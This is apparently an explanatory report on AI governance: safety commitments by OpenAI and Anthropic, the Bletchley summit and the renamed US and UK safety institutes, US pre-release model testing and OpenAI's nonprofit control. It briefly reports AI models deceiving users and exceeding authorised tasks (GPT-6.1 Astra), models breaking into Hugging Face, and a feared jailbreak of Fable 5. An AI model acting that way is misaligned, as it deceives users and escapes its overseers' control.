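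In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured so far, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received anything close to its share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI never formally withdrew the promise, and outsiders could not have noticed any shortfall because the company did not publish how much compute it had or who used it. Anthropic, by contrast, recorded its changes in a public log, where critics could find them.

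In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, six months after Anthropic had widened its own. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

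A company can also hold back a model without having promised to. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

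OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a launch, but this was an easier decision than the one Anthropic's old policy could have required. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Under its 2023 promise, Anthropic might have had to hold back a model that worked well and that customers wanted to buy until it had built the necessary safeguards.

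## The Bletchley summit and the government AI safety institutes

Anthropic had to publish a new policy to drop its pledge to pause. Governments can abandon a declaration more quietly by signing a different one the next year. The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in November 2023, has lost prominence this way. An *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, is harder to abandon because it has employees and a budget. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the summit, and both still exist under other names.

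### What Britain wanted and what the countries signed

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hoped to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation but was reluctant to regulate AI domestically. In a speech a week before the summit, he said Britain would not rush to regulate and announced an AI Safety Institute. The summit and the institute let him lead on the issue without a bill, so both were at least partly tactical. The summit's official aim, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

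The delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) announced a "world-first agreement" and stressed that both the United States and China had joined it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check.

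On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list. Like the declaration, the statement was not binding, but it described work that the new institutes could start immediately.

Britain built its institute from a taskforce it had already given £100 million. In London on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

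### The later summits and the scientific report

South Korea co-hosted the next summit with Britain in May 2024, when companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. CSIS describes a general shift at these meetings from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government complained that the statement had too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest in the risks. Both countries endorsed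 the New Delhi declaration, which was general and voluntary and required little of them.

No government has renounced the Bletchley Declaration or needed to. The text still stands, as the European Community's invitation to new members did during the Cold War. The summits have also continued, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Governments have other reasons to host, such as prestige and investment, so the summits can continue without the concern that started them.

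The International AI Safety Report has kept closer to its original purpose. At Bletchley, governments backed a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI and its risks, which Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead. He and his colleagues published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, with contributions from about 100 experts. The British institute provides the secretariat, and the summits have provided deadlines. The report also does not recommend particular policies, so governments have less to object to. Even so, the United States did not back the second edition.

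### Two institutes with new names and missions

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American change was messier. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the new name would still include "safety". Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but continue to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

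In the autumn of 2026 President Trump began to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to change how people see the technology. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The second renaming changed the center's name more than its role. In its announcement, NIST (2025) described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. The current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI".

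The center's tasks are further from the Bletchley agenda than either its old or new name suggests. Its staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' models. They must also represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an odd task for a body that Harris announced at a summit on international cooperation.

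| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team that has lost people; no permanent director |
| Main work | Testing models, research on safeguards, advice to ministers, secretariat for the International AI Safety Report | Testing models for security risks, assessing foreign models, helping industry write voluntary standards |
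| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own |

The British budget figure is an estimate from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, which puts the American allocation at about an eighth of that amount. The British government has also announced £500 million on top of an earlier £200 million, but that money covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing.

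In April 2026 the government hired a director for the American center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems.

According to ABC News, two former officials say that the center's managers have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and altered or buried findings would be hard to detect while the center publishes nothing.

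### Why an office outlasts a declaration

A new commerce secretary in 2025 who wanted nothing more to do with Bletchley could have ignored the declaration without any effort, but closing the US AI Safety Institute would have meant giving up several things, most of which had accumulated since 2023.

The saving would have been tiny. Federal Budget IQ reports that for fiscal 2026 Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the center out of NIST's $1.85 billion, about half of one per cent. A named sum also gives legislators something to defend. In April 2026 members of the House urged the appropriations committees to fund NIST's AI work fully (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). But the protection is weak, because "up to" sets a maximum and no minimum.

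The secretary would also have dispersed the staff. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI companies pay them much more than a government does. If an accident had later persuaded the secretary to start again, hiring a new team could have taken a year or more. The risk of losing staff who are hard to replace protects an institute less as they leave by choice, as they have in Washington.

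The staff had built up access as well as skill. Companies let them examine unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. A replacement office would have had to renegotiate those terms and persuade the companies that it could protect their information. Companies also have their own reasons to want one competent federal office, since they might otherwise have to deal with several that know less. ABC News reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

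Foreign governments had set up counterparts by then. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and that November their institutes held their first network meeting in San Francisco. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. If the United States had closed its institute, the others could have kept agreeing on measurement methods without it, which a government that wants American dominance of international standards would not like.

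Finally, changing the institute's mission was easier for Lutnick than closing it. He could present it as a Trump administration project, while the staff kept their jobs and the companies kept their contact with it. Officials can change an office's mission quickly, but to revise the Bletchley Declaration they would have to go back to all its signatories. The office lasts partly because its managers can change its purpose, so its survival should not much reassure anyone who cared about the original one.

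### Whether this is lock-in

The American institute would have been easy to abolish, because the commerce secretary could have closed it without a vote in Congress. Biden's executive order had set out much of its work, but the institute belonged to the Commerce Department, so it did not close when Trump revoked the order. Budget cutters could also have closed it almost by accident. Axios reports that it narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then led.

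So reversal would have been easy, but nobody chose it. Axios notes that both Republicans and Democrats thought the institute important. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, likewise credits support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the work to continue and so had an interest in describing the support as broad.

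Budget documents are better evidence. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than a quarter, not counting projects that Congress had specifically directed. An increase this large makes it unlikely that officials kept the center only because closing it was awkward.

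Trump's officials in effect chose the center again for their own reasons, because they wanted a body that could test Chinese models and assess threats to national security. The American center is therefore a poor example of lock-in. Its survival is also weak evidence of how well it works, since the same administration has left it without a permanent director since July.

Britain's institute is a better candidate for a lasting commitment. It has survived three prime ministers from two parties, and the scientific report and the international network both depend on it, so closing it would disrupt more people's work. But every prime minister so far has wanted the institute, so nobody has tested how much resistance closing it would meet. A minister could still close it without an act of Parliament.

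### Proposals to put the American center into law

Members of Congress from both parties want to make the center harder to abolish. In February 2026, Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would write the center into the law that governs NIST, with a mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI. The center's 17 functions would include developing testing methods, protecting against chemical and biological threats, and listing occupations that need more training. The bill would make the center permanent but would not let it require companies to hand over their models, so it would have to work from public information or whatever companies volunteered.

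In June the House science committee unanimously approved a similar bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Senate bill uses the 2025 name, and the administration has since adopted a third name.

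A statute would make the center harder to close, since a secretary could no longer do it alone. It would not guarantee money, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress still has to provide the funds each year. A future administration could leave the center open with almost no staff.

The two parties could also lose the bill in a larger dispute over *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader AI act that would write the center into law and preempt some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the preemption would cover laws on developing models and expire after three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had welcomed the center's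 survival a year earlier, so tying the center to preemption could lose it some supporters.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed another international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

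- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third would go beyond the California and New York laws, from which legislators dropped mandatory outside audits. The first and last are broad enough for almost any government to sign.

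Burnham's position resembles Sunak's in 2023. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common international standards before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. The compact may be worth having, but it also gives ministers a reason to delay a bill.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain will need the United States and China to support the compact. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which required almost nothing of them. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a stricter text, and the American center has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation. If Britain weakens the compact until everybody can sign, governments may forget it as easily as they forgot the Bletchley Declaration.

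Unlike Sunak, Burnham has an institute with three years' experience. At his request, its staff published a letter on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries and to AI companies, and its staff are due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Even if the G20 does not agree on a compact, the staff could offer those standards to the other institutes and to companies one at a time.

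## Voluntary government testing of new models in the United States

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to let the US AI Safety Institute test their new models. By the summer of 2026 the White House was approving the first customers for new models, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two that were already on sale. Congress passed no law on the subject in that time. Nobody can yet tell whether the arrangement will become permanent or end when the officials who run it leave.

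The 2024 agreements let NIST, the institute's parent agency, "receive access to major new models" before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for publishing test results and left out other leading developers. The Trump administration could have let the practice lapse, but in May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

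Officials became worried in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. They drafted an executive order under which the government could examine such a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. In May Trump called off the signing because he thought the draft too burdensome, and on 2 June he signed a very similar text. According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the two notable changes were a shorter limit of 30 days and a consulting role for the Secretary of Commerce.

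### How the June order works

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives most of the work to security agencies. They must develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then volunteer to:

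- ask whether a model it is building is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day limit restrains the government less than it seems to, because the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. If a developer submits a model on 1 March and the 30 days begin only after a three-week decision, the first partners receive the model around 21 April. The order also doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so a release in June would be consistent with the text. The developer could not sue under the order for faster treatment, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

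Under Section 3(c), the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Why refusing became expensive

The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, an official told Axios in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Officials then apparently learned from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that they feared would give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. The Commerce Department acted on 12 June, three days after the launch, according to RUSI's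 *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

The department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. It did this under export controls, which it had used mainly to restrict goods such as advanced chips. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not check each customer's nationality. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it to. Customers got the models back on 1 July.

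On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

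*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) notes that until then, the administration could have been singling out Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February over whether to designate it a "supply chain risk". The request to OpenAI showed that officials wanted control over other companies' releases too. But OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows whether the government would have used export controls against it.

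### Whether this is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. He accepts that no single step created one, but says that together the steps let the government set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have it. He sees the directive against Anthropic as an implicit threat to any company that refuses to cooperate. Conner worries most about abuse, since a president could secretly delay a model from a company he dislikes or give one political party early access to a new model.

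Conner (2026) continued the argument in October with *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests unreleased models. If the institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it might have to wait until the Americans have finished testing.

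Conner is a critic of the administration, but people with different politics have reached the same conclusion. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary preapproval system.

The main reply is that no statute compels anyone to take part. A Just Security article on 8 June noted that the order invokes none, and predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a permit scheme without "plausible statutory backing". The order also sets no penalty for staying out, and a new president could revoke it in a day, as Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

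This reply describes the order correctly, but it appeared four days before the Commerce Department showed that it didn't need the order because it already had export-control powers. Whether those powers allow it to stop a domestic release is a separate legal question. Transformer argues that Congress did not design them for this, and a company could make that argument in court. Anthropic got its models back after 19 days, so its compliance is little evidence of how a judge would have ruled.

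Conner goes too far in calling the directive a stark contradiction of the order, because the disclaimer never covered the department's other powers. For a company planning a launch, however, that legal distinction matters less than what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic turned down a request and lost two products for almost three weeks, while OpenAI accepted one and waited 12 days for a full release. These are only two cases, both from before officials had finished the framework, but a company's lawyers would probably advise it to accept a request.

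"Licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on the largest developers, but the testing arrangement has no statute, published standards or route of appeal. This makes it easier to abuse or abolish than an ordinary licence.

### What would harden the arrangement

Officials have already repeated the practice many times. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), and the government had to list the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), 28 of the 30 are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, identifying partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The names came from confidential customer lists the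 companies had submitted.

The first message was sent a day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the finished framework, which is dated 31 July. Officials were therefore writing down a process they had already begun to use. The 28 messages may concern only a few models, but with each round, companies learn what officials want and can plan for it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers in June to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Companies that have built the wait into their schedules and assigned staff to deal with the NSA have made the kind of investment Pierson describes.

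The secrecy of the terms has a more complicated influence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration discussed the framework with large AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and that smaller labs were unhappy that the administration was keeping the rules private. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the government to publish the terms.

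The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October officials refused to release any of the 30 records, which total 60 pages, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. They argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The legal basis is also secret. The only record they cited on that subject is a 24 May draft of the order, which includes a discussion with government lawyers.

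Secrecy can help the testing rules last. Companies that know the rules gain an advantage over rivals that don't, and may defend the system for that reason, while critics cannot object to clauses they have never read. But rules are normally harder to change once others have built procedures around them, and insurers, cloud providers and foreign governments cannot do that with an unpublished document. Officials could also rewrite it without anyone outside noticing. Secrecy is therefore more likely to entrench the officials' discretion than any particular rule.

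The threat of export controls may be the hardest part to undo. Using them once was enough for the department to give weight to every later request. A new president who revoked the order would still have the power to impose them, and companies would remember June 2026. Only a court or Congress could remove the threat.

Legislators may also copy the arrangement. The Great American AI Act, the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would establish a voluntary federal testing programme in law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) says this programme parallels the June order. Since the draft came out shortly after the order, the sponsors may have written the testing provision independently.

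From the beginning, some people saw the order as a first step. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) regretted that it provided a framework for regulation without making anything mandatory. Skadden told clients that the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### What would end it

The president could easily revoke the order at any time. NIST's agreements with the five companies are separate, so officials would have to end those as well. The practice began in 2024 and continued after the president revoked an earlier order in January 2025.

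Voluntary testing could also suffer from neglect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order came with no new money. The order also set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for fiscal 2027. If the agencies lack staff to test models, developers may tire of waiting, or officials may start passing models with little scrutiny.

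Officials might also decide that the danger has passed. In June one official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks. But officials were still clearing partners in mid-September. Either strengthening the defences took longer than expected, or the practice had begun to continue beyond its original purpose.

They could also lose interest in government testing because they prefer self-regulation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The pledge concerns internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering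 whether to give the pledge legal force. The pledge and government testing could run side by side, or the audits could give officials a reason to stop testing models themselves.

The companies could end the arrangement by refusing together, because the government would then have to withdraw most of the country's leading models or back down. A joint refusal seems unlikely, because each company would benefit from complying while its rivals were held up, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. That is consistent with its complaint in June, since a company can dislike improvised requests and still want a published law.

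### Congress and the November elections

A statute could replace the informal arrangement or make a stricter version permanent. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating one with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

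In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

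The two proposals differ on who has to go to court. Under the Senate draft, the government could act first, and the developer might lose weeks of sales while it sued. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to win in court before it could stop a release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that rule after losing two models in June. The rule would also protect companies against a president with a grudge, though it could slow the response to a real emergency. Either bill would make the power much harder to abolish than it is under the June order, because a new president could not repeal a law alone.

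The November elections could not change who runs the framework, because the presidency was not on the ballot. They did limit the time available for these bills, which lapse if the old Congress does not pass them before the new one meets in January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and rebuild their majorities.

Before the 2026 midterms, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the House, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The committee could demand the framework and the clearance messages, and the House could create it without the president's signature. Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist giving up their role, and the administration could fight the subpoenas.

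### What would show lock-in by the end of 2027

| Evidence | Would suggest lock-in | Would suggest it is still easy to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A developer declines to take part | Officials punish it, or major customers refuse the model | It releases the model without trouble |
| A court case | A judge lets the government use export controls to stop a domestic release | A judge rejects this use |
| Legislation | Congress gives an agency power to test or block models | Bills lapse, and the arrangement rests on the order alone |
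| Money | Congress funds the testing as a separate budget item | Agencies keep relying on existing funds and borrowed staff |
| Other people's rules | Insurers, infrastructure operators or allied governments require American clearance | Only the developers and the officials take any notice |

A developer's refusal to take part would be the most informative event, because continued participation by every developer could mean either that they find the testing useful or that they are afraid to stop. Without a refusal, the best evidence that the arrangement has outlasted its original reason would be officials still clearing partners for models with no unusual hacking ability, or after declaring the government's systems secure.

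Even if every sign suggested lock-in by the end of 2027, that would show only that leaving the arrangement had become harder. The next president, due to take office in January 2029, may be the first with a reason to abolish it.

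## OpenAI's founding promise to be a nonprofit

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Eleven years later, a nonprofit still appoints the directors of the company, which now has annual revenue of around $50 billion. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders planned to end that control, but two state attorneys general used charity rules far older than AI to stop them.

### What the promise was for

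*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the founding text, in which OpenAI stated its goal of advancing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fortune (2015) reported that backers including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business had donated $1 billion, and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

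Emails that came out in later litigation show what the founders hoped to gain. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that somebody was almost certain to build advanced AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while its staff earned start-up pay. That November, Musk urged the others to announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, so they wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI has since said that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

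The founders also had to recruit people to whom Google could easily offer more money. Ilya Sutskever, whom MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) called a "wunderkind" of deep learning, left Google to direct the research. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to colleagues that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to advanced AI, although sharing everything was best for recruitment in the short term. He was writing about openness, so this doesn't prove that the nonprofit form persuaded anyone to join. But researchers thinking of leaving Google had little to go on except the founders' promises, which may have been sincere, and a charity's legal duties made those promises easier to believe.

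### How charity law holds a promise

Suppose a family gives a charity a building for a free library. Thirty years later, the property is very valuable, and the directors want it for a hotel company they own. They may sell it only at a fair price, and the proceeds must still pay for libraries. If they sell it to the hotel company for less, they breach their duty to the charity's purpose, even if they announced the sale and deceived nobody. Consumer law is much weaker here because it generally lets a company drop a promise if it does so publicly.

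The people a charity serves, such as a library's readers, usually can't sue, so the state does it for them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a statute that makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate in California. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California, so both states supervise it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity".

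A charity's purpose does not expire, so an attorney general can act on a breach that happens decades after the gift. In California, the attorney general generally has ten years from the breach to sue.

### Attempts to loosen it

The founders soon concluded that donors would never give enough. Early in 2018 Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI or merging it into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board.

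In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that the nonprofit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. This structure arguably kept the founding promise, because a charity still controlled the business and would collect most of the gains if they became very large.

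OpenAI came to want far more capital, and said in December 2024 that investors providing that much expected conventional shares. It proposed to turn the business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would receive shares in the company and run charitable programmes, but would no longer control it.

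Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, after early reports of the plan. California's, Rob Bonta, was also making inquiries. One difficulty was the price of control over OpenAI, which was very valuable and which the nonprofit, as a charity, could not give away. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Markup (2025) that the nonprofit should get at least $30 billion for control alone.

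In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI still told Bonta that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions". Jennings's office says the two attorneys general prompted the change of plan. Her office has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also mentioned its discussions with them when it announced the decision.

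### The terms of October 2025

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the new plan in October 2025, after more than a year of review. OpenAI accepted these conditions, among others:

- the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- on safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns;
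- the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk thresholds;
- the company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year;
- the nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control, or moves either headquarters out of the state.

The Foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent, worth roughly $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft got about 27 per cent. The Foundation promised $25 billion for work on health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The Foundation's stake has since fallen to about 22.5 per cent.

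| | Company of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Structure since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit | Directors the nonprofit does not choose | The nonprofit, by choosing the directors |
| What investors can earn | A capped amount | No cap | No cap |
| What the nonprofit owns | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value advisers would set | About 26 per cent at first |

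The attorneys general preserved the term in the first row of the 2019 arrangement but not the terms in the other two. Under that arrangement, the nonprofit would have received most of OpenAI's value if the company became worth many trillions of dollars. The nonprofit now owns less than a quarter of the company and has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

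Control is also less permanent than the list suggests. The nonprofit holds it through special Class N shares, and the California memorandum lets the nonprofit's own board decide whether to give them up. Suppose the board agreed in 2029 to surrender them for $60 billion because investors disliked the arrangement. It would have to notify the attorney general first, and the 21 days would not begin until the notice contained all the material facts. The attorney general could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense but could not veto the deal. To stop it, the state would have to persuade a court that the directors were betraying the charity's purpose.

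### Musk v. OpenAI

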